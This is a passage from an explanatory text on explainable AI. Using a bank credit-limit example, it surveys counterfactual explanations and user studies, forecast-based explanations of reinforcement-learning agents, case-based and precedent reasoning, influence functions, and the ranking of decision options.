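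Alex also has no margin for error, because at a utilisation of 41% the score is 39.5 and the bank refuses. An interval counterfactual reduces this risk by giving a range for each input, so that every combination within the ranges leads to the desired decision. For example, the bank could tell Alex that it would approve any application with a payment rate of 88% to 92%, a utilisation of 30% to 36% and three loans, since the worst combination scores 40.4. This still assumes that the bank won't change its rule before Alex applies again.

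### Experiments with causal and counterfactual explanations

Most methods for generating counterfactuals have never been tested with users. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers, fewer than 20% of which included a user test. Three recent studies compared how people respond to such explanations, but none let participants change something and apply again, so they can't show whether counterfactuals work as advice.

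In the smallest study, Trapp and colleagues showed 17 people six puzzling situations in a smart home or office. In one, for example, a meeting room was locked. The causal explanation was that it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual explanation was that the door would be open if it were 8:30 or later. Participants ranked the two types of explanation and the option of no explanation.

Neither type of explanation was a clear overall favourite. On a five-point scale, participants rated the language of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) but the content of counterfactuals slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and the explanation told them how. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through personal contacts. The paired explanations also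 sometimes used different facts, so a preference could reflect the facts and not the form of the explanation. In one scene, the causal explanation was that the lights were at 70% because only one person was in the room, but the counterfactual was about connecting a device to the projector.

Celar and Byrne avoided this by giving the same facts in both forms. In their familiar domain, an app judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. A causal explanation might be that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units of alcohol, and the counterfactual that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. In the unfamiliar domain, an app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The cases were the same except for their technical labels, such as "pH" in place of "units of alcohol".

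Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, rated how helpful each explanation was, and then judged 16 new cases without any help. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. Familiarity with the topic made more difference. On average, participants were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

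In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases were about themselves and decided whether to drive or to handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app's slightly more often if they had seen counterfactuals, but this advantage held for only 8 of the 16 cases, and causal explanations did better in 6. Counterfactuals helped when it was safe to go ahead, and causal explanations helped when it wasn't. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is more effective when it explicitly mentions the bad outcome. But the same pattern would appear if people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to drive, which would not be an improvement.

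In two further experiments, with 184 and 186 people, the app was always wrong, and the form of the explanation made no significant difference to helpfulness ratings or accuracy. Participants agreed with the app less often about alcohol (42% to 43% of the time) than about the chemicals (52% to 53%), because they could rely on their own knowledge of alcohol. Someone who knows little about credit scoring would presumably also be more likely to agree with a system that is wrong.

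Celar and Byrne's counterfactuals gave only a direction, such as "more units". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared counterfactuals that gave exact values with interval counterfactuals, which gave ranges. Their 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanations, another received SHAP values, and the other two each received one type of counterfactual, showing what would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

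In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's prediction and estimated the true price. The table compares each group's error with that of the group without explanations, on a standardised scale. A negative number means a smaller error than that group's.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Exact counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

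Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. Exact values narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. These results are weak evidence that intervals are better, though Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior.

In the next 20 rounds, participants had to predict the model's output before seeing it, and no group did better than the others. The explanations may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that people learned from them how the model worked.

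In the last 30 rounds, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all 10 facts about the house. When 3 of the facts were hidden, every group relied on the model in most rounds, and the explanations made no significant difference. Relying on the model was usually sensible in this study, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people who had seen intervals would have followed a bad model.

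## What did the system expect to happen next?

A delivery robot that turns left changes its own situation and then has to choose again, so the reason for the turn may lie several steps ahead. Explaining the turn can require describing the situations that the robot's software predicted would follow from each choice. A classifier or scoring rule has no such predictions to describe, because its task ends when it produces a label or score. "Expected" here means only that the software computed or stored a prediction of what would follow.

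Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, observe that explanations of such systems often borrow methods made for classifiers. These methods show which parts of the surroundings prompted an action, but not what the action was supposed to achieve. People, by contrast, usually explain their own behaviour by what they intended. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. The closest type in the list by Chari and colleagues is the simulation-based explanation, which answers "What would happen if this recommendation is followed?"

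### States, actions and expected return

Most research on this kind of content concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. It uses four basic terms:

- A state is the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position and battery level.
- An action is something the program can do in a state.
- A policy is the rule, usually learned, that selects an action in each state.
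- The expected return is the sum of all future rewards, averaged over the ways events could turn out.

The expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot gets 20 points for delivering a parcel, loses 1 point per minute and loses 50 points if it bumps into someone. A bump doesn't stop the delivery, and future rewards aren't discounted (γ = 1). The lobby route takes 4 minutes and has a 10% chance of a bump. The courtyard route takes 7 minutes and has a 2% chance. The robot takes the courtyard because its expected return is 12, compared with 11 for the lobby. Those two totals don't show that the courtyard's advantage is a lower risk of bumping into someone.

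### Simulating the alternative

One way to find out is to simulate both routes. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed a method for this and illustrated it with a program that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of right as far as the wall and then up. The method works as follows:

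1. Turn the question into an alternative policy by adding a bonus to the values of the actions the user named. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the learned policy.
2. Simulate both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model of how actions change the state.
3. Translate the simulated states into terms the user knows, such as "next to the monster".
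4. Report the consequences that occur under one policy and not the other.

The answer might be that the learned route reaches the goal, while the user's route ends beside the monster.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that this method follows only the most likely course of events. For the delivery robot, the most likely trip through the lobby involves no bump, so simulating that trip would show only that the courtyard takes three minutes longer. The explanation would leave out the risk of a bump, which is why the robot chose the courtyard, and the choice would look like a mistake.

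Ruggeri and colleagues also object that the method needs a complete model of the environment. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest learning one from data, but small errors in a learned model can accumulate over a long simulation.

### Splitting the return by goal

Reward decomposition divides the expected return into named parts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the method to work by Juozapaitis and colleagues in 2019. Before training, the designer writes the reward as a sum of parts, one for each type of reward c. The program then learns a separate expected return for each part, and these add up to the total:

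Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the delivery robot, the parts are:

| | Lobby | Courtyard | Courtyard minus lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | +20 | 0 |
| Time | −4 | −7 | −3 |
| Bumps | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Expected return | 11 | 12 | +1 |

The courtyard route loses 3 more points for time but 4 fewer for expected bumps. Delivery is the largest number in both columns, but it doesn't help explain the choice because it is the same for both routes.

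The table resembles a feature attribution, but its rows are future consequences, not inputs. It doesn't show which sensor readings from the lobby led to the 10% forecast. It also combines probability with severity, so −5 could equally mean a certain loss of 5 points.

### Recording predictions during training

If the penalty for a bump were 37.5 points instead of 50, both routes would have an expected return of 12.25. Someone who saw only that number could not tell which route the robot would take. Yau and colleagues use a similar tie to prove that nobody can, in general, recover a program's expected future states from its Q-values after training. In their example, a program can start by going up or down and collect a reward of 2 either way, so the starting state has a value of 2 whichever path the program follows.

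Their solution is to record the missing information while the program learns. A "belief map", H, stores how often the program predicts it will visit each state after a given action. Each time the program updates a Q-value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (1ₛₐ + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a))

In this formula, α sets the size of each update, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest value in that state. The term 1ₛₐ adds one visit to the current state and action. Multiplying the predicted visits by the reward for each one and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value. This equality is guaranteed if the program stores its values in a table that starts at zero. It isn't guaranteed for neural networks, although Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still useful there.

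One example is a blackjack program trained on a small, fixed set of past games. It stops drawing cards too early, and its belief map shows that it overestimates the chance of going over 21. The map is faithful to what the program learned to predict, even though the prediction is wrong. A simulation with the real odds would not reveal this error, because it would show only what is likely to happen.

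A clerk or a second program can still write the explanation after the decision, but someone has to set up the record before training begins. The belief map is therefore more like a trace than a reconstruction.

### Spreading the return over time

More recent methods break the expected return down by when the rewards arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) modifies game-playing programs to predict a separate reward for each of the next N steps, plus one figure for everything later. The program adds up these predictions to choose its action, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision.

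If the risk of a bump falls in minute 2 in the lobby and in minute 5 in the courtyard, the delivery robot's predictions are:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −1 | −6 | −1 | +19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Courtyard | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | +19 | 12 |

Timing can be the only reason for a choice. In an example from Towers and colleagues, a drone can collect four coins worth 1 point each along one path, or a chest worth 4 points at the end of another. Most of the coins come sooner than the chest, so with a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26, and the drone takes the coins.

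Ruggeri and colleagues instead predict the probability of named events at each future step. They tested this on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast shows the taxi most likely picking up its passenger at step 4 or 5. With 9 units, it shows a detour to refuel and no pick-up until about step 18. A user can find the policy's threshold for refuelling by comparing the two forecasts.

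The taxi's world is simple enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could measure the errors in the forecasts. These were very small on average, but for actions the taxi did not choose, the largest errors ranged from about 21 to 78 percentage points, depending on the event, compared with 12 to 28 points for actions it chose. An explanation of why the taxi went south instead of east depends on the forecasts for both directions, so it could occasionally be badly wrong.

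### Alex's default forecast

The bank's forecast for Alex contains the same kind of information for a single step. The action is an increase of €2,000 or €500, and the predicted state is default or repayment. The predicted chance of default is 20% with the €2,000 increase and 15% with the €500 increase.

The forecast omits the chance that Alex will default without an increase, which would be a useful comparison. If that chance is 14%, an extra €500 adds only one percentage point to the risk, but if it is 5%, the increase adds ten.

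The scoring rule does not use the forecast, but a loan officer might have read it and offered €500 instead of €2,000 as a result. The forecast would then be a reason for the decision.

### Do people understand these explanations?

Results for reward decomposition depend on what the researchers asked. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested how well 124 people understood a program that played a simple strategy game. People who saw both bars showing the expected reward of each type and maps of the parts of the screen the program focused on did significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Neither the bars nor the maps significantly improved understanding by themselves.

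*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a clearer benefit. In both environments tested, reward decomposition helped participants judge which rewards a program prioritized. This was an easier test, since participants could read much of the answer directly from the chart.

People also seem to want more than the contrast between two courses of action. In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, the 82 participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave ample information. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found that complete explanations of a policy were often preferred to contrastive ones and never worse, at least when their length was reasonable.

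For people who supervise automated systems, the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, describe three levels:

- Level 1: the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2: its reasoning and the constraints it considered.
- Level 3: the outcomes it predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of these predictions.

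An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. The display is meant to help operators trust the system to the right degree, so it should lower their trust if it shows that the system is unreliable.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues, summarising their own experiments, report that operators consistently performed better as systems became more transparent. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the three-level model, and found a favourable overall trend, though results varied with the task and the type of system. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* adds that some studies found no benefit, or found that transparency made people too ready to agree with the system. These findings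 concern transparency in general, so they are only weak evidence about forecasts.

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people identify a program's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of single moments in the game and asked which goal the program had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

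| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of what followed a similar moment in training | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps, as text and a chart | 34.9% |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The two explanations about the future did best, but the reward forecast helped with only one goal. With it, participants identified the program that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because that program was the only one with negative rewards. They did little better than chance on the other goals, and they rated the reward forecast the hardest explanation to understand. The video was much more successful, but it is closer to a precedent than a forecast because it shows something that had already happened in training.

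In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted a program's next action more accurately after reading explanations of its behaviour written by a language model. The explanations did not differ significantly from those written by human experts. A person can predict the next action by recognising a pattern in the program's behaviour, without knowing what outcome the program predicts.

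In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of how the surroundings would have had to look for the program to act as those people wanted. A model trained to predict earlier states from later ones generated the pictures. Seventy participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, then chose the cause from 16 possible answers. Those who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the video and still images.

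This is a large difference, but the task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the programs only in unchanged surroundings, so the pictures tended to show the kitchen as it was before the change, and participants could look for what was different.

### Checking a forecast against events

Later events can test a forecast, unlike most other parts of an explanation. They can show whether customers default as often as the bank predicted, but not whether it listed the correct inputs or quoted the correct rule. One customer isn't enough for this test, because a 20% chance of default is compatible with either outcome. If the bank approves 100 customers with that forecast and 35 default, the forecasts were almost certainly too low.

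Even then, a letter that told one of these customers 20% was faithful if the system really had predicted 20%. A letter that gave the more accurate 35% would have misreported the system's prediction and hidden the error from anyone trying to find out why the bank approved so many bad risks.

Forecasts are hardest to check for options that nobody chose. The bank refused Alex a €2,000 increase, so it will never see whether Alex would have defaulted after getting it. The bank can look at similar customers who got one, but it may have approved them because they were safer in ways the forecast doesn't take into account.

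## Which past cases resemble this one?

The bank can also explain Alex's refusal by pointing to Cara, a past applicant with similar figures whom it refused as well. This answers the question that Chari and colleagues give as an example for case-based explanations: "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" Researchers use the word "example" for at least four different things, however, and each makes a different claim about the decision:

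| Kind of example | What the software computes | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest past case | The distance between the new case and each stored case | A similar case had this outcome |
| Prototype | Which case best represents a group, such as the one closest on average to the others | The new case looks like a typical member of the group |
| Influential training case | How the model's output would change if the case had counted for more or less in training | The model learned to give this output partly from this case |
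| Forcing precedent | Whether the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome on every input | Any other decision would be inconsistent |

A prototype can be very different from the case it is meant to explain. Suppose the bank's most typical refused applicant has a payment rate of 85%, a card utilisation of 75% and five open loans, which gives a score of 10.5. This applicant gives a fair idea of what refusals look like, but Alex, who was only 10 points short, would learn little from the example.

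### Deciding by past cases

Case-based reasoning means solving a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing or adapting its solution. Computer scientists have built programs that work this way since the early 1980s. The programs' answers are easy to explain, because the retrieved case is the reason for each one.

Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested the approach on decisions about whether people are healthy enough to drive, in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*. Clear rules settle many of these decisions, and medical experts at the Dutch driving certification office decide the rest. The office was reluctant to use machine learning because it is hard to explain. Nouwens and colleagues set aside a quarter of 30,584 past cases for testing. For each test case, a program found the most similar case among the others and suggested the decision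 made in that case. The suggestion matched the human decision in 91.8% of 7,630 test cases.

The bank's rule, by contrast, calculates Alex's score from three inputs and doesn't use Cara's application, so deleting her record would leave the score at 30. Her case illustrates the refusal but isn't a reason for it, so a letter that read "we refused you because we refused a similar applicant" would be false.

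### The choice of similarity measure

"Similar" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to measure it. Suppose the bank's records also include Ben, who had the same payment rate and utilisation as Alex but no open loans. Ben scored 42, and the bank approved his increase. Whether Ben or Cara is closer to Alex depends on the measure:

| Measure | Distance to Cara | Distance to Ben | Nearest case |
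|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs that differ | 2 | 1 | Ben |
| Sum of the differences | 4 | 3 | Ben |
| Differences divided by typical deviations (4, 15 and 1) | 0.63 | 3 | Cara |
| Differences multiplied by the rule's weights | 2.6 | 12 | Cara |

The explanation depends on which case the bank cites. Cara's case suggests that the bank treats people like Alex consistently, while Ben's suggests that Alex's loans were the problem. Both cases are real, and the bank could truthfully call either one the most similar, depending on how it measures similarity. An applicant who doesn't know the measure can't tell whether the bank chose it for a good reason or because it produced a convenient example.

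Real measures contain many such choices. In the Dutch experiment, the difference between two numbers is the gap between them divided by their sum, so eyesight values of 0.1 and 0.2 count as seven times as far apart as 1.0 and 1.1. Any two different written comments get a difference of 0.75, and two dates reach the maximum difference of 1 when they are 10,000 days apart. If several cases tie for most similar, the program picks one arbitrarily.

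Programs that retrieve medical images have the same problem. A doctor who submits a picture of a tissue sample probably wants earlier samples with the same disease, but a program that measures similarity by colour could return samples that happen to have the same stain.

### HYPO and CATO

Lawyers have a more demanding idea of similarity. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of fizzy water and a coffee urn as similar to a car because all of them were dangerous but didn't look it. A measure based on everyday resemblance would not have grouped them together.

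HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, therefore compared cases on legally relevant scales called dimensions. It dealt with disputes about trade secrets in the United States, and had 13 dimensions and 33 past cases. One end of a dimension favours the plaintiff and the other end favours the defendant. HYPO used them to build an argument in three steps:

1. One side cites a past case that it resembles and that ended the way it wants.
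2. The other side distinguishes that case, meaning that it points out differences that matter, and cites counterexamples.
3. The first side distinguishes the counterexamples, stresses its strengths and tries to show that its weaknesses aren't fatal.

In a dispute over the manufacture of rivets, for example, the plaintiff in HYPO's argument cites *Space Aero v Darling*. The defendant can reply that the rivet maker had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, which had not happened in *Space Aero*, and can cite two cases that defendants won. *Space Aero* shared three dimensions with the dispute and one of the defendant's cases shared only two, but HYPO did not rank *Space Aero* higher, because it ranked one case above another only if the first had all the second's shared dimensions and at least one more.

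Ashley developed CATO with his student Vincent Aleven. It replaced dimensions with factors, which are facts that favour one side and are either present or absent. It also linked specific factors to more general ones, so it could argue that a difference between cases did or didn't matter.

HYPO and CATO could generate arguments for either side. Beginning in 2011, John Horty instead studied when past cases leave a court only one consistent decision.

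### The a fortiori argument against Alex

In Horty's simplest model, a past case forces the outcome of a new one if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome on every input. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about the risk of reoffending. If a court has classed a 30-year-old with five earlier offences as high risk, it must do the same with a 24-year-old who has ten, assuming that youth and earlier offences both increase the risk.

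Applied to Alex, the test looks like this:

| Input | What favours refusal | Cara (refused) | Alex | At least as strong for refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rate | Lower | 92% | 90% | Yes |
| Card utilisation | Higher | 58% | 60% | Yes |
| Open loans | More | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Alex is no better than Cara on any input, so the bank can't consistently refuse Cara and approve Alex. To follow this argument, Alex only needs to know which direction of each input counts against an applicant. The argument doesn't use a similarity measure, the rule's weights or the required score.

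The model also assumes that each input always counts in the same direction, regardless of the other inputs. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an older counterexample about jogging, in which rain and heat are each a reason to stay at home but together might be a reason to go out. If a bank's model had such interactions, a precedent could appear to force a decision when it doesn't.

### When Alex is better on one input

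Suppose Alex's payment rate were 94%. Alex would then be better than Cara on that input and worse on utilisation, so Cara's refusal would no longer mean that Alex must be refused too. This caution is sensible because, with a payment rate of 90% but no open loans, Alex would still be worse than Cara on two inputs, yet the bank would approve the increase.

A method by Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, deals with such cases by staging an argument about the model's decision. It starts by citing a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. With Alex's payment rate at 94%, the argument could go as follows:

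1. The defender of the refusal cites Cara.
2. The opponent replies that Alex has a better payment rate.
3. The defender answers that Alex's higher utilisation compensates for this.

The defender's answer is wrong about the bank's rule. The better payment rate adds 1.6 points and the higher utilisation subtracts only 1, so Alex would score 33.2, slightly more than Cara. The bank would still refuse Alex, but only because 33.2 is below 40.

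Prakken and Ratsma's method can't detect this because it has no access to the model. They acknowledge that the explanation can "fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". The method instead provides a justification, in the form of a set of assumptions under which past cases would support the decision. Someone who disagrees with one of the assumptions has grounds to criticise the decision.

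The method can also justify any decision. Peters, Bex and Prakken point out in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* that the defender may say a difference doesn't matter without naming anything that compensates for it. If the bank's software had approved Alex by mistake, the defender could cite an approved applicant who was better on all three inputs and then dismiss all three differences. A reader would at least notice how weak that defence was. In Prakken and Ratsma's tests, which used correct outcomes, the defender rarely needed to dismiss differences this way.

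A bigger practical difficulty is that many past cases are equally good precedents. In tests on data about mushrooms, telephone customers and university applicants, Prakken and Ratsma found an average of 77 to 106 best precedents for each case. The method has no further basis for choosing among them, so the case a person sees depends partly on chance.

### Conflicting precedents

Two past cases can force opposite outcomes. Suppose again that the bank raised the required score in June, and that in May it had approved someone with exactly Alex's figures. That approval would force the bank to approve Alex, but Cara's later refusal would force it to refuse Alex. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) calls the usual assumption that past cases are consistent unrealistic for law, and ranks precedents by court level and by time. The bank could likewise give priority to cases decided under its current policy.

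Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are. They counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome. Only 8% of cases were consistent in data on 5,873 American defendants, which recorded whether each reoffended within two years. A few unusual people caused most of the conflicts. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. By a fortiori reasoning, his case forced the same outcome for 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend.

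The researchers then kept only age and the number of earlier offences, and replaced the record of whether each person reoffended with the output of a simple risk rule. All the cases were now consistent, and six of them were enough to determine the outcomes of the rest. This is because a rule can treat people with similar records the same way, even though those people may go on to behave differently. A bank that wants to cite precedents should therefore use its past decisions. If it instead tells Alex that one similar customer later defaulted, it is offering very weak evidence for a forecast.

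Human decisions can also be inconsistent. Nouwens and colleagues could apply a fortiori reasoning to 15,843 of the Dutch driving cases, but only 54.5% of these were consistent. Some experts may have been stricter than others, but the researchers also found that some inputs had been assigned the wrong direction.

Past cases forced a single decision in 2,926 of the 7,630 test cases. The published figures imply that, in those 2,926 cases, the forced decision matched the human one about 94% of the time, while copying the most similar past case would have matched about 95% of the time. An argument from precedent can therefore sound much stricter than "this case looks similar" without predicting the experts' decisions any better.

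Peters and colleagues tried using the argument method to make decisions instead of defending them. They no longer allowed empty replies, and used SHAP values to decide which inputs were important enough to compensate for others. On the reoffending data, the method could justify both outcomes in 86% or 97% of cases, depending on how they applied the SHAP values. A person given an explanation with only the winning side would not learn that the method could also justify the opposite outcome.

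### Training cases that influenced the model

A past case can affect a decision without resembling it if the developers used it to train the model. The most direct way to measure its effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the outputs. Doing this for thousands of cases takes too long, so influence functions estimate the result. Koh and Liang applied this older statistical technique to modern machine learning in 2017. The formula is:

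influence of z on x = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training case, x is the case to explain and f(x) is the model's output for it. The formula combines three quantities:

- ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on z changes as its parameters (the numbers it learned) change.
- H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly all the training data together hold the parameters in place.
- ∇f(x) describes how the output for x changes as the parameters change.

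The result estimates how the output for x would change if z had counted slightly more in training. A negative value means z lowered the output. The estimate assumes that training found the best possible parameters and that the change is small, so it can be inaccurate for large neural networks.

Suppose the bank had fitted its weights to the repayment records of past customers. A customer with 12 open loans who repaid everything would have made the deduction for loans smaller, and so raised Alex's score, although the two have little in common. Cara might have had no influence, because the bank refused her and may have had no repayment record to train on. If someone at the bank chose the weights by hand, there are no influential training cases.

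Influential cases are mainly useful to developers, who can check them for errors. Alex might reasonably doubt that a stranger's 12 loans are relevant to the refusal.

### Twin systems

Kenny and Keane proposed the twin system, which pairs a neural network with a case-based program that uses the same data. According to Prakken and Ratsma, the case-based program takes its weights from the network and uses them to search for the nearest case. It therefore looks for cases that the network treats alike, even if they don't look alike to a person.

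Multiplying each difference by its weight in the bank's rule gives a distance of 2.6 for Cara and 12 for Ben (the last row of the table comparing them), so the twin would select Cara. A neural network is harder to match because the same input can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

A case chosen by a twin is more informative about the model than one chosen by an unrelated measure. But the network didn't look up that case when it made its decision, and the twin's quality is limited by that of the weights it extracts. Developers can partly check these weights by testing how often the twin's nearest case has the same outcome as the network's output.

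### Semi-factual cases and near misses

A semi-factual is a changed set of inputs for which the decision stays the same, usually introduced with "even if". For example, even if Alex had paid every bill on time, the bank would have refused. Knowing this could save Alex from working for a year on a perfect payment record in the hope that it would be enough.

Real cases can serve the same purpose. Cara had a better payment rate and lower utilisation than Alex, but the bank still refused her. Every forcing precedent that differs from the new case works as a semi-factual, because the earlier applicant was at least as well qualified and got the same result.

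A near miss is a similar case with the opposite outcome. Ben's case is a near miss for Alex's. Like a counterfactual, it shows a change that would have been enough to reverse the decision. It also shows that a real customer has had that combination of figures, which a calculated counterfactual doesn't guarantee. It doesn't show how Ben came to have no loans or whether Alex could do the same.

Prakken and Ratsma suggest showing cases with the opposite outcome when precedents conflict or when the argument would otherwise end at once. On their full datasets, the argument ended almost immediately for more than 90% of cases, because the cited case had no differences that the opponent could use. Conflicts are also a useful sign that the model may be less accurate. On the data about telephone customers, the best model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.89 for consistent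 cases and 0.72 for inconsistent ones.

### Wrong precedents and other people's data

A precedent shows that a decision agrees with an earlier one, but the earlier one may have been wrong. If the bank recorded Cara's utilisation as 58% when it was really 38%, her true score was 42.6 and the bank should have approved her. Refusing her would then be no basis for refusing Alex. Systematic errors are worse, because a bank that had always treated customers from one district unfairly would have many precedents for doing it again, and each new refusal would add another. Courts can set aside a bad precedent, for instance when the judges overlooked an earlier decision that bound them, but a program that only searches for similar cases can't.

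Showing a precedent also discloses someone else's information. To let Alex check the comparison, the bank would have to reveal Cara's payment record, utilisation and number of loans, and that she was refused. Leaving out her name may not hide her identity if Alex knows her or few people have applied.

The bank could instead write, "We refused an applicant who was at least as well placed as you on all three inputs." This reveals less, but Alex could still work out that the applicant had a payment rate of at least 90%, a utilisation of at most 60% and no more than three loans. Alex would also have to take the bank's word that the applicant exists. An invented example or a prototype averaged from many customers would protect Cara completely or almost completely, but neither would show that the bank had ever refused anyone like Alex.

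## What other options were there, and why did they rank lower?

The scoring rule that refused Alex compared no options, since it only checked whether the score reached 40. Suppose instead that the bank lets an offer program choose between a €2,000 increase, a €500 increase and no change. The program uses the default forecasts to calculate what the bank can expect to earn from each candidate option, and picks the highest figure:

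expected profit = chance of repayment × profit − chance of default × loss

| Option | Profit if Alex repays | Loss if Alex defaults | Chance of default | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | €0 | €0 | – | €0 |
| €500 increase | €50 | €300 | 15% | −€2.50 |
| €2,000 increase | €200 | €1,200 | 20% | −€80 |

For the €500 increase, the calculation is 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 300 = −2.50.

From a bare refusal, Alex would learn only that the bank chose "no change". The list of options shows that the bank also considered a smaller increase, and the scores show that this option fell short by just €2.50. If its default forecast had been 14% instead of 15%, its expected profit would have been €1 and the bank would have offered it. Alex could reasonably ask the bank to check that forecast, or could apply for €500 again in a few months. The €2,000 increase is much less likely to be approved,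 because its forecast would have to fall from 20% to about 14%.

A margin means little unless the reader knows how accurate the scores are. If the forecasts are often wrong by a percentage point, the order of the first two options is unreliable, although the third option's lower ranking is still fairly reliable.

### Pros, cons and dominance

Unlike expected profit, which combines the considerations into one number, a list of pros and cons keeps them separate. Compared with the €2,000 increase, the €500 increase has a lower chance of default and a smaller loss, but it also earns less. The list is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the bank weighed these points, so the same list could accompany a decision to offer €2,000.

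Some options can be ranked without weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Suppose the program also considered a €500 increase with a €10 discount, which has the same default forecast and the same possible loss as the ordinary €500 increase but earns only €40. The ordinary increase dominates it, so the bank can reject the discounted one however much it cares about risk. Alex would prefer the discount, so the explanation has to make clear whose interests are counted. None of the three original options dominates another, because each riskier option also has a higher possible profit.

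How clear a decision looks also depends on whether the bank compares the chosen option with the second-best one or with the other options as a group. These are the two comparisons that Nunes and Jannach found. "No change" beats the second-best option by €2.50 but beats the average of the two increases by €41.25. Both figures are correct, but a bank that wanted the refusal to look inevitable would use the larger one.

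### Options considered and options added later

Suppose Alex asks why the bank didn't offer €300. The program never considered that option, so it would be false to say it "ranked lower". A clerk could run the forecast now. If the forecast gave a 14% chance of default, and the bank would make €30 without a default or lose €180 with one, the expected profit would be €0.60, which is better than no change.

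The program therefore ranked its three options correctly, but its list was incomplete. A clerk who didn't mention the gap, or who listed €300 among the rejected options, would hide the mistake. An explanation can usefully include alternatives that someone worked out afterwards if it labels them as such. A reviewer can check those labels against the saved list of options.

### Why a score does not explain a rank

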